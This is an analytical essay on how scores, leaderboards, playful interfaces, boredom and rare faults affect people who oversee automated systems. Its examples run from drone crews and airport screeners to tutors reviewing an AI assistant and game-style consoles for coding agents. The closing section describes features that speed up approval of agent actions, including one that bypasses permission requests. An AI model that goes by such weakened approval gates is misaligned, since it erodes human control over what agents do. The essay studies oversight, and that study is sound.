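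Some Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb its employee leaderboard, according to a *Financial Times* report that Roytburg (2026) summarises in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Amazon had told them that usage figures would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching anyway. A leaderboard can evidently put pressure on people even when no official reward depends on it.

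Reports conflict on why Meta's ranking ended. Fortune (2026) writes that Meta and Amazon dropped their tracking after employees set AI to useless tasks. The notice on Meta's leaderboard, which Munis quotes, is more direct evidence, and the reason given there was that the leaderboard's data had been shared outside the company. Meta said the employee had chosen to close it.

One argument for such rankings is that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive, as an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed pointed out. Meta's chief technology officer said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. That is one person's estimate of one engineer, and it doesn't show that a colleague who spends as much will get the same result.

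Such a ranking is a problem for oversight because it rewards people for setting agents to work but not for checking what the agents did. Nobody can read 281 billion tokens in a month. An employee who stops an agent to examine its plan uses fewer tokens than one who lets it run, and so ranks lower. These reports describe wasted work, but none counts harmful actions that employees failed to notice.

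### Value capture

People can chase a score while knowing that it's a poor measure of their work. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, which he calls value capture. A person has values that are rich and hard to put into words, such as being healthy or doing careful work. She then enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number such as a step count or a ranking, and the simplified version takes over her reasoning about what to do.

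The Amazon employees who ran trivial tasks do not fit this description well. They knew the tasks were trivial, so they still had their own idea of useful work, but they set it aside to rank higher. Ukrainian crews don't clearly fit it either. Points buy drones, so a unit that needs drones has reason to want points whatever it thinks of the scheme. Dymytro saw that some point-scoring strikes were useless and objected to putting a price on death at all, which he would have had no reason to do if he had come to see points as the purpose of fighting.

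In the trading trials, people made extra trades for points worth next to nothing, although their pay depended on their portfolios. That looks more like capture, because the reward was too small to explain it. But the British participants traded for only five minutes. They may have been curious about the points or enjoyed winning them, without any change in what they valued.

GitHub is the best candidate. After the site removed its streak counters, developers could still see from their contribution calendars whether they had worked every day, but some gave up their streaks. This suggests that they had been working for the displayed number. A more ordinary explanation is that they had kept up their streaks to impress employers, who look at GitHub profiles, and lost that incentive when the counters disappeared. Moldon and colleagues could not distinguish these motives using activity records.

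They also looked at about 1,600 developers who had joined challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many of those who reached day 100 stopped before day 105. The round number clearly influenced when they stopped, but the developers had picked the goal themselves and were free to drop it after reaching it. Nguyen worries instead about people who adopt a measure that an institution designed for its own purposes and stop asking whether it suits them.

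A score can also change how people judge their work without changing the work itself. In Clare's drone experiment, the false reference line lowered people's confidence over just two 20-minute missions, but not the area they covered. This change in how people judge their work is one part of value capture.

Whether an overseer is gaming a score or has been captured by it affects how soon anyone finds out that the score is bad. Suppose her manager ranks reviewers by approvals per hour. If she is gaming the ranking, she knows she is skipping the reading. She can tell the manager, and she may start reading again when the ranking is dropped. If she has been captured by it, she believes a high rank proves that she reviews well. She would have nothing to report, and the manager would learn of the problem only from the harmful actions she approved.

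## Icons, cartoons and distance: how the picture on the screen affects responsibility

A display can also change how responsible people feel for what they do with it. Cummings uses the term moral buffer for an interface that distances users from the consequences of their decisions. One of her examples is a tool for planning missile strikes whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. Cummings argues that such an innocent-looking helper could make the planners feel more detached from the fact that they were preparing to kill people.

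### The moral buffer, premise by premise

Cummings argues that distance makes people less reluctant to fire a missile. From 1,000 miles away, they know that someone may suffer, but they neither see nor hear it.

Her next premise is that automation makes it easier for people to shift responsibility to the machine. She cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. She also describes APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Doctors who follow it can tell themselves that the computer decided to end life support. APACHE doesn't look like a game, so a moral buffer doesn't require game-like graphics.

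Playful graphics, such as the dog, add to the detachment. Cummings considers the reply that a friendly picture spares planners some stress, but she thinks making the task seem more fun is the wrong way to reduce stress. She reports no comparison of planners who had the dog with planners who didn't, so the example illustrates her argument without testing it.

All of this concerns how people feel. The worry is about their decisions, so the argument also depends on people deciding less carefully when they feel less responsible. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield* describes critics who argue that soldiers have less reason to prevent mistakes if they can blame a decision aid for them. That is plausible, but someone could also feel less responsible and still check just as thoroughly.

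A moral buffer is part of a tool or procedure, whereas moral disengagement, a term from the psychologist Albert Bandura, happens in a person. People disengage morally when they switch off the self-censure that would normally stop them from doing harm, for instance by using euphemisms or regarding their victims as less than human. A planner could use the cartoon tool and remain fully aware of what a missile does, and a soldier with a rifle can disengage without a screen. Cummings claims that buffers make disengagement easier.

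### Milgram's figures and the effect of distance

Cummings supports the premise about distance with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, when he made mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. According to Cummings, 70% of volunteers refused when they could see him, compared with 35% when he was out of contact.

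The 70% comes from a version in which volunteers had to hold the man's hand on the shock plate. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the counts against Milgram's handwritten records. Each version below had 40 volunteers.

| Where the man was | Went on to 450 volts | Stopped before then |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 26 | 35% |
| Next room, cries audible | 25 | 37.5% |
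| Same room | 16 | 60% |
| Same room, volunteer holds his hand on the plate | 12 | 70% |

So putting the man in sight raised refusals by 25 percentage points, not 35. Because the groups were small, the 95% interval is wide, at about 4 to 46 points. Cummings is still right about the direction of the effect, but hearing the man's cries produced only one extra refusal. This suggests that being in the same room as a victim matters more than hearing his pain, though the groups were too small to rule out a substantial effect of the cries.

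Distance seems to have made people less likely to resist an order, but it did not make them cruel on its own. In another version, the man was again in the next room, but volunteers could choose the shock level themselves, and only one of 40 went to the maximum.

The version of Milgram's experiment closest to supervisory control supports Cummings's point about passing on responsibility. The volunteer only read out the questions while another person, an actor, gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 volunteers carried on to the end. Because the partner was a person, the result doesn't show that people would defer to a machine in the same way. Haslam and colleagues also caution that many volunteers doubted the set-up and that the experimenter often departed from his script.

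Cummings also relies on Dave Grossman, a military psychologist who claims that resistance to killing falls as distance grows, from hand-to-hand fighting to bombing. Grossman reports almost no refusals to fire from far away, and he calls killing through screens and sights "Nintendo warfare". His account rests partly on S. L. A. Marshall's claim that most American riflemen in the Second World War did not fire at the enemy, which historians dispute. Even if refusals become rarer with distance, distance may not be the reason, because bomber crews differ from infantrymen in other ways, such as the danger they face and what they aim at. A greater willingness to fire also doesn't mean that people choose their targets less carefully.

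An experiment with ladybugs controls for more of these differences. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes how Abraham Rutchick and colleagues asked 317 students to drop ladybugs into a grinding machine that was secretly harmless. Students had to kill at least two and could kill up to ten. Those sitting beside the machine killed fewer than those who operated it over a video link. Among the students using the link, it made no significant difference whether they believed the machine was in the same building or across the country. This suggests that the screen had more effect than the distance, at least with insects. But since the students were allowed to kill all ten, a higher count shows that they were less reluctant to kill and doesn't show that their judgment was worse.

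### Drone crews and the "cubicle warrior"

The ethicists Royakkers and van Est apply similar reasoning to drone operators, whom they call cubicle warriors. In their view, an operator who sees people as shapes on a screen comes to regard them as less than human. He then no longer fully understands what his decisions do, so it is unreasonable to hold him responsible for them. Enemark, in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, quotes their fear that such operators could become "too relaxed, too unaffected by killing".

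Enemark replies that operators' accounts tend to contradict this. Scott Swanson, who fired a missile from a drone over Afghanistan in October 2001, wrote 13 years later that the image of a body thrown into the air had stayed with him and that the strike "felt nothing like a video game". But few operators have spoken publicly, and those who were deeply affected may be more likely to.

For *Drone crews and moral engagement*, Lee (2017) observed British crews of the Reaper, an armed drone, during operations against Islamic State and interviewed 72 members of the Reaper community. One pilot described watching a man for weeks, learning when he ate and prayed and seeing him play with his children. After a strike, the crew kept watching as his family received the body. Crews also regularly refused shots that could have killed civilians, sometimes while soldiers on their own side were under fire.

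Lee was answering an article by Bandura, who replied in *Moral disengagement revisited* (2017) that soldiers can be morally engaged with their mission but disengaged from the killing it requires. One operator had called Islamic State fighters "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against" because of their atrocities. Lee considers this a legitimate moral comparison, while Bandura thinks the operator was treating his enemy as subhuman.

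Bandura's distinction makes sense, but it is hard to test with interviews because he can attribute a crew member's distress to engagement with the mission and his calm to disengagement from the killing. Bandura also notes that British crews supported troops on the ground under strict rules, whereas American drones struck suspected terrorists in places with little intelligence from the ground. If he is right, crews could make very different mistakes while looking at similar screens.

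Lee's crews show that distance and a screen are not enough to make people indifferent. But they watched detailed video of particular people, not a map of icons. Cummings's missile planner might never see anyone at the target. Replacing the video with abstract symbols, as some have suggested to reduce operators' stress, would remove much of what engaged Lee's crews.

Some of the harm that crews report is moral injury, the guilt or shame of violating one's deeply held convictions. It differs from post-traumatic stress disorder, and medical surveys can miss it. Enemark cites a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in which 4.3% had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, compared with 10–18% of military personnel returning from deployment. The lower rate may reflect the operators' physical safety, so it doesn't show that they were detached.

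We can't judge how careful a decision to strike was by the distress that follows it. A pilot may grieve over a strike that he checked for weeks, while another who hurried and killed the wrong person may never find out. Even distress felt at the time doesn't guarantee a better decision. Milgram (1963) reports sweating, trembling and stuttering among volunteers in an experiment where 26 of 40 still went up to the highest shock level.

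The refused shots are better evidence of care, because crews made those decisions before anyone was harmed. But Lee doesn't say how many shots crews refused, or how often the strikes they carried out hit the wrong people. The British crews also had instructions to cause no civilian casualties, so their restraint may have come as much from that rule as from what they saw.

### Feeling less responsible without choosing worse

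Experiments can record decisions and feelings separately. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) had 31 Belgian military cadets play drone operators on a simulated battlefield. The cadets saw a grid where each grey square stood for ten allied soldiers and a white square stood for an enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five allies died. Attacking removed the enemy, but in the difficult cases it put 10, 20 or 30 allies at risk, each with a 10% to 50% chance of dying. With 20 allies at a 40% risk, for example, an attack would kill eight on average, compared with five if the cadet held fire.

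Each cadet worked with three levels of help. The responsibility scale ran from −100 to 100. The last column includes both easy and difficult cases.

| Help from the system | Felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Danger area marked | 84 | 94.1% |
| Danger area and a risk scale | 72 | 92.6% |
| Danger area and a recommendation | 59 | 95.8% |

The cadets felt less responsible when the system recommended an answer, but their choices were no worse. They did slightly better than with the risk scale, and the difference from the basic display was not statistically significant (p = .089). This counts against the assumption that people who feel less responsible decide less carefully. But the system always recommended the option with the lowest expected losses, so the cadets could choose well just by following it. The experiment could not show whether they would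 have caught a wrong recommendation.

Salatino and colleagues also found no significant change in how often cadets attacked (p = .07), but the attack rate, which was 54%, is a weak measure of care. The difficult cases came in 15 combinations of numbers and risk. Attacking lost fewer allies in seven of them, holding fire lost fewer in another seven, and one was a tie. A perfectly careful cadet would therefore attack about half the time, and so would one who chose at random.

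The cadets also estimated the time between confirming a choice and hearing a tone. People usually judge this interval to be shorter when they have acted intentionally, so psychologists use the estimates as an indirect measure of the feeling of causing what happens, known as the sense of agency. The level of help made no detectable difference to the estimates. The measure may not be very reliable here, because it suggested less agency in difficult cases than in easy ones, while a later experiment with cadets found the opposite.

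That later experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), compared an aggressive AI adviser with a conservative one. The advice influenced cadets' choices in the difficult cases, and they felt less responsible with either adviser than with none. A drop in felt responsibility therefore doesn't indicate whether an adviser is pushing people towards attacking or holding back.

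Bad advice can make people's judgments much less accurate. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then asked them to recall how one of the images had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. In the first experiment, the 135 participants were initially correct 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their answers and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. By a rough calculation from these figures, they abandoned about half of their correct answers and about seven in ten of their wrong ones, so they were not simply obeying the robot.

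The participants had seen a reminder that mistakes could kill children, and they said they took the task seriously. They were also more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Despite caring about the victims, they were still swayed by bad advice, perhaps because they were unsure what they had seen and could not check.

Handing a decision to a machine can also make selfish behaviour easier. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved ChatGPT in dividing money gave less to the other person than people who decided alone. Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat* reports that, across 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, participants cheated more when they could delegate the act to AI. These people stood to gain from passing on responsibility. An overseer usually has no such direct gain, although approving without reading saves her work.

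### Changing only the picture

It is hard to find an experiment that changes only how realistic or playful the graphics are and then counts people's mistakes in decisions that could harm someone. Cummings's claim about the cartoon dog therefore remains largely untested. Lumsden and colleagues' attention task comes fairly close to such an experiment, and people did worse on its cowboy version than on the plain one. But their mistakes could not harm anyone, and the decorated pictures may simply have been harder to tell apart.

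The clearest test of whether a picture changes how people treat someone else used blurred faces. In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) asked people to divide $2 between themselves and a partner whose face was either clear or blurred. When each participant saw only one kind of face, those with blurred partners gave 14 cents less. When each participant saw both kinds, the gap was 29 cents, perhaps because the contrast drew attention to the blur. The 14-cent gap is a better guide for console operators, who normally see one style of display. In a third experiment, with live video calls, the gap was 17 cents.

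Participants also divided money between the partner and a charity, so they had nothing to gain. Blurring had no detectable effect in the first experiment, shifted money towards the charity in the second and shifted it towards the partner in the third. Köbis and colleagues have no convincing explanation for this. An overseer who weighs harm to one person against the needs of others faces a choice more like this one, so the consistent result about selfishness may not apply to her.

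A blurred face also differs from a cartoon because it hides who someone is. Guo (2021) compared photographs, random numbers and self-designed cartoon avatars as identifiers for players in a game about contributing to a common fund. Whether players had any identifier at all mattered most. But the pictures represented the people making the decisions, so the experiment is more about being identifiable to others than about seeing a victim.

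Artificial graphics can even make people more reluctant to cause harm. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) had volunteers give shocks to a computer-generated woman they knew wasn't real. Of the 23 who saw and heard her, six stopped early and 12 said that they had wanted to stop. All 11 who received only her typed answers gave every shock, and one of them had wanted to stop. The picture cannot explain the whole difference, because only the visible woman protested. Still, the volunteers who responded to her with stress were hardly detached by the graphics.

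A helper's appearance may matter less than its advice. Holbrook and colleagues found that a physically present robot influenced people's decisions no more than one projected on a screen. In a second experiment, people trusted the most humanlike version of a virtual robot only modestly more than the least humanlike. Cuteness could have a different effect. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* links childlike features to what people expect an AI avatar to choose in a moral dilemma, but it doesn't measure how carefully people decide with such an avatar present.

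## Boredom, rare faults and planted test cases

A plain console also carries a risk, because its operator has little to do when the automation works well, and bored people stop watching. A drone operator can spend most of a 12-hour shift watching and waiting, according to MIT News. In 2009, the crew of a Northwest Airlines flight flew 150 miles past Minneapolis. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues list automation among the causes in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. If points, challenges or a livelier display keep operators watching, they could prevent harm that would occur with a plain console.

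Boredom is the best reason to use game elements. There is fair evidence that dull work makes people's attention wander, but much less evidence that game elements bring it back to the faults.

### Attention over a long watch

In a vigilance task, someone watches for a long time for signals that seldom come. Detection tends to get worse as the watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. CASRA (2018), a Zurich research centre for airport security, reports that performance often drops within 30 minutes, and within five to ten minutes if the task is very demanding. Airport screeners got worse after ten minutes when their workload was high. So both strain and idleness wear down attention, and a console that adds stimulation to already demanding work could make detection worse.

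Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describes two explanations for lapses in attention. Hancock blames the displays in typical laboratory tasks, which bore people and take away their sense of control, and which real workplaces may not share. Warm and colleagues argue that automation turns people who used to act into people who monitor, which makes lapses more likely however good the display is. A better screen could solve much of the problem if Hancock is right, but not if Warm is, because the operator would still have nothing to do but monitor.

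### Four hours with little to do

Cummings's laboratory at MIT tested how people cope with low workload. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) had people supervise several simulated vehicles with the help of an automated planner. The setup was similar to Clare's later experiment but gave people far less to do. Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) appear to describe the same experiment in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. It lasted four hours, and the system needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to Mkrtchyan and colleagues, people were distracted for about 44% of the time and gave the screen their full attention for 34%.

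Hart found that people who paid more attention did better, especially at tracking targets, but that low workload did not necessarily lower performance. The second-best participant scored only 1% below the best while regularly switching between the screen and other things. Mastracchio and colleagues say he was distracted almost a third of the time, while Mkrtchyan and colleagues put the figure at about 45%. The higher figure fits better with Mastracchio and colleagues' own statement that four of the top five participants were distracted more than a third of the time.

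Switching attention may work well when the system prompts the operator, as it often did here, but it is riskier when the operator has to notice a fault unprompted.

The simulator looked like a video game, but people still got bored with it. There was no plain version for comparison, so we can't tell whether one would have left them more distracted. Experienced gamers were worse at destroying hostile targets. People also made work for themselves: New Atlas reports that the mission needed their input 5% of the time, but they kept busy for 11%. Hart found that the busier ones were better at searching and destroying but interfered with the automation's tracking, so activity that relieves boredom can also disturb a system that was working.

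Mkrtchyan and colleagues then tried to imitate the second-best participant's switching. Nine students each supervised vehicles for two four-hour sessions, with books, laptops and phones within reach and a $250 gift card for the best score. In one session, doorbell-like chimes sounded at a varying rate to draw them back to the screen. The chimes did not significantly change attention or scores, though scores were slightly lower with them. The chimes confused some students by sounding when they were already watching.

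This was a poor test of the idea, because these students were distracted only 12% of the time. The least attentive student seemed to follow the chimes, and he scored above the average for the session with chimes, but lower than he did in his other session.

### The prevalence effect

Rarity itself makes people miss targets, even in tasks much shorter than a drone shift. This is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%.

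*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "nothing there", a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not detectably change, and professionals were affected about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

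This tendency is partly sensible, because the payoff formula for stopping an action also requires more evidence when harm is rare. It becomes a mistake when a miss does far more harm than the person's habits allow for.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and concluded that people miss the rare ones mainly because their minds wander. If so, a more absorbing task should help. The two explanations are hard to separate using error counts alone, because someone who drifts off and answers "nothing there" by default makes fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which can look much like a lean toward that answer. Both could also be true, since a person who expects to find nothing has less reason to concentrate.

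Caruso and colleagues' most useful result for console designers is that people leaned more towards reporting no target when they learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback shows that there was nothing to find, so people learn how rare the targets are. A cheerful tick after each correct approval, as in a game, could therefore teach an overseer to expect no faults. Summaries after a block of cases did not have this effect, though all six estimates for summaries came from one publication.

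### How airports plant false threats

Airports deal with the rarity of real threats by adding fake ones. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the principle to psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The modern system is called threat image projection (TIP). *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, explains how it works.

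The software picks a small share of bags, usually 1% to 4%, and inserts a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of each. The screener knows the system is running but not which images it has altered. She presses a button to report a threat or lets the bag through, and immediately sees a message if she has found or missed a planted one. When she finds one, the picture disappears and she examines the bag again without it. If she reports something the system did not plant, staff inspect the bag.

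Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which airports that adopted TIP detected more threats than those that had not. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging. These results are encouraging, but airports that adopt TIP may differ in other ways, and outsiders can't easily check because its performance data are classified.

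Becker and colleagues therefore tested planted targets in the laboratory, where students looked for letters among similar shapes. In one experiment the target could be a T or an O, and 80% of the planted targets were the same letter. Detection of that letter in the real cases rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, when all the planted targets were of one kind, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students did not inspect more items when there were planted targets, but they looked first at shapes that resembled the ones planted most often, which may explain these results.

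Planting worked even when students received no feedback on the planted cases, although students who received feedback were more accurate overall. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting helps mainly by making the target seem more common.

The benefit might be smaller at an airport. Planted cases made up a quarter of all cases in the experiment with the two letters, but only 2.9% of bags at the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied. In breast screening, having two people examine each image is another way to catch more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve sensitivity over this method.

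Less is known about false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase with planted targets, but their students hardly ever mistook another shape for a target, so the study had little chance of showing one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it raised false alarms too. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms at their airport because the system recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

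### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50

Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, or 1 in 1,000. Her employer then alters 190 of the harmless ones to look harmful, so 200 of the 10,000 now appear harmful, or 1 in 50. Before she looks at an action, the odds against it being harmful or altered have fallen from 999:1 to 49:1.

This lowers the likelihood ratio at which she should stop an action to about a twentieth of its previous value, just as if every miss had become 20 times as bad. This holds even if she knows that some cases are planted, as long as she can't tell which ones and missing one counts against her.

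The table shows results for two overseers, both with a d′ of 2.49, as in the earlier examples. One treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, and the other treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| | Nothing planted | 190 planted |
|---|---|---|
| **Both errors equally bad** | | |
| Truly harmful actions stopped (of 10) | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 0.3 | 24 |
| **A miss 100 times as bad** | | |
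| Truly harmful actions stopped (of 10) | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 150 | 1,655 |

Each overseer catches about three more of the real faults, but planting reduces the total harm from errors for only one of them. If a miss really does 100 units of harm and a false alarm 1, the total falls from about 940 to about 650 for the overseer who had weighed both errors equally. It rises from about 520 to about 1,720 for the overseer who had weighed them correctly, because she now stops so many sound actions.

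Planting test cases therefore helps people who allow too much, but it can harm the work of people who already strike the right balance. The calculation assumes that planting changes only how readily she stops things. If it also keeps her alert or draws her eye to the right details, as Becker and colleagues' eye tracking suggests, she could catch more faults without as many false alarms.

### When planted cases look planted

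A screener who learns to recognise fake threats will score well but may still miss a real bomb. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, with 83 professional screeners and 600 images from an airport's own system. In almost one in six images, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, like a bomb askew in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt lay straight.

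Screeners found these threats slightly more easily. The researchers estimated that perfectly aligned threats would have raised the airport's miss rate for planted items from 11.7% to 12.8%. In other images, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. This flaw did not help screeners, perhaps because they noticed it only after finding the threat.

Planting threats in bags that were too easy to search caused a bigger distortion. A real smuggler would probably choose a cluttered bag, and when Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the images with little clutter, detection was about ten percentage points lower.

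Scores on planted threats still help predict how well screeners detect smuggled items. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle in prohibited items. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's planted-threat score, the odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half. But screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the planted threats, so a 90% detection rate for planted threats does not imply a 90% rate for real ones.

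Scores on planted threats also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have started to recognize the pictures, since each type of machine used a library of about 1,000 pictures and the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year.

The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score too low on planted threats, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on these scores. Buser and colleagues' figures imply that separating strong screeners from weak ones well enough for such decisions takes an average of 214 planted threats per person. With threats planted in 2.9% of bags, a screener would need to check about 7,400 bags to see that many. A weekly ranking based on a handful of planted cases would mostly reflect luck.

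Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who reports something suspicious and learns from the feedback that it was not planted may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. They recommend frequent covert tests alongside TIP so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

### Enjoyment and accuracy

TIP resembles a game in that screeners hunt for hidden objects and learn the result at once. Their remark that it made work more engaging is plausible, but people can enjoy a task more without doing it better, as happened when Lumsden and colleagues added points to an attention task. In the other attention test with a game version, people did worse on that version when targets were rare, which is evidence against making overseers' screens more game-like to keep them interested.

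Rewards and motivation look more promising than decoration. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward reduces the prevalence effect when people search for several kinds of target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people's own interest in the task also reduces the effect, as does misleading feedback about their performance. Caruso and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers gave false feedback by counting some correct "nothing there" answers as misses.

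An employer could hardly keep up such a deception for long, and it can also cause false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

For people who oversee AI systems, the dull work is often reading one similar output after another rather than waiting hours for something to happen. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who did this for three months on a university statistics course, where 159 students discussed their exercises with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week, looked for poor behaviour by the assistant and wrote feedback on how it should have behaved. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and handed out four questionnaires.

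By the second workshop all eight tutors described the task as repetitive, and one said it was "like a chore". Their other main complaint was that they could not see whether their feedback changed anything. For most of the term it changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before it affected students. The team used it only once, in week 9, when they rewrote the assistant's instructions to request shorter explanations and hints that gave less away.

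The researchers introduced a new interface at the same time. It let tutors filter conversations, for instance by length, save them for later and share interesting ones with each other. Tutors could also send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. Seven of the eight valued the control that the filter gave them, and one said that sharing created "a sense of community". (Some had already been sharing anonymised conversations in private chats.) In the questionnaires, however, all but one tutor rated the task's connection to other people the same as before or lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing may have made the tutors more aware of what the work lacked.

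Tutors still doubted whether their work mattered. They noticed that the assistant had changed but could not connect their weekly feedback to continuing improvements. They also disagreed about what the assistant ought to do, and one realised that they had judged the same behaviour a problem in one chat and the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because somebody has to decide how the assistant should behave and make sure feedback reaches it. A game would visibly reward each review, but if the review had no real effect, the reward would only hide the problem.

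The filter may also lead tutors to miss mistakes. They liked it partly because they could pick the most stimulating conversations, and the assistant's mistakes may be in the dull ones. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, saw a similar tendency in four workshops where psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred other approaches, such as looking at borderline cases or at places where the AI was likely to be wrong. Some, however, concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which makes the job more pleasant but doesn't make them more likely to find errors.

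The workshops led to twelve recommendations for oversight interfaces, intended to make the work stimulating and its demands tolerable, let people develop mastery and autonomy, and connect them to others. The three-month study tried some of these in practice, but it is too small to show how well they work. Seven of the eight tutors liked the filter, but even if they had been a random sample of overseers, that result would be compatible with anything from about 47% to nearly 100% of overseers liking it. The tutors were all advanced students in computing-related fields on one course, and they used the new interface for only about three weeks, near the end of term when their other work was increasing. The changes were introduced together and there was no comparison group, so the tutors' comments are the main evidence of which ones helped. The researchers studied how the tutors experienced the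 work and did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

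## Game-style consoles for AI agents and the approval of their actions

Developers who run several AI coding agents at once usually have something to respond to, unlike the tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex reads and edits files, runs commands and tests its own work. Depending on its settings, it also pauses to ask for approval before certain actions. A single agent's requests interrupt the developer only occasionally, but when ten agents are running, at least one is nearly always waiting. To keep up, a few programmers have built consoles modelled on strategy games.

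### AgentCraft

In the London conference talk *AgentCraft*, Salomon (2026) demonstrated one of these consoles. Each figure on its map represents a live coding session, which the user can direct by typing or speaking. The map shows the computer's file system, with folders as areas and files as rooms, and each figure appears in the room of the file it is working on. A side panel summarises what every agent is trying to do, and a list records which agent changed what and when. When agents need a question answered or a plan approved, the user cycles through them with a shortcut key, as strategy game players do to jump between units.

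Salomon found that he could run more agents this way, "but only for a short amount of time". He could hold only so many ideas in his head before he got tired, and cycling through the agents still took a lot of time.

He therefore added features that reduce the number of decisions. Agents now look for useful jobs themselves and offer them as "quests", which he launches with a button. In a "campaign", he sets a broad goal and approves a plan, and a supervising program manages the agents inside a container, an isolated part of the computer. Finished work arrives in bundles containing the changes, the reasons for them, screenshots and videos, so he can review it quickly.

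This is a developer's account of his own product, and he measured neither his speed nor his mistakes. A quick key would probably let an overseer add only a few agents unless she also spent less time reading each request. If each agent needs an answer every five minutes, and she spends 20 seconds finding each request and 40 seconds reading and answering it, she can keep up with five agents. If the key cuts the search to two seconds, she can keep up with seven. To run 20, she would also have to cut the time she spends reading and answering each request to 13 seconds.

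### Features that show state and features that speed up consent

Other game-like tools focus more on showing what agents are doing. Tide Commander, which Alcala describes in *Command Center for AI Coding Agents (Claude Code + Codex)*, draws agents as characters on a three-dimensional battlefield. Each has a "mana bar", named after the reserve of magic in fantasy games, which shows how much of its context window (the text it can take into account at once) is in use. Age of Agents shows agents going to a mine, a library or a market while they work. In *Watching a game simulation to understand what my AI agents are up*, Belshaw describes keeping it open on an old iPad to see how the agents are doing and when they need attention.

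| Feature | Tool | What it does for the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Map of files and list of changes | AgentCraft | Shows where each agent is working and what it has changed |
| Mana bar | Tide Commander | Shows how full an agent's context window is |
| Figures at work or waiting | Age of Agents | Shows which agents need attention |
| Quick key | AgentCraft | Speeds up consent by bringing up the next agent that needs an answer |
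| Option to bypass permission | Tide Commander | Removes approval requests for a chosen agent |
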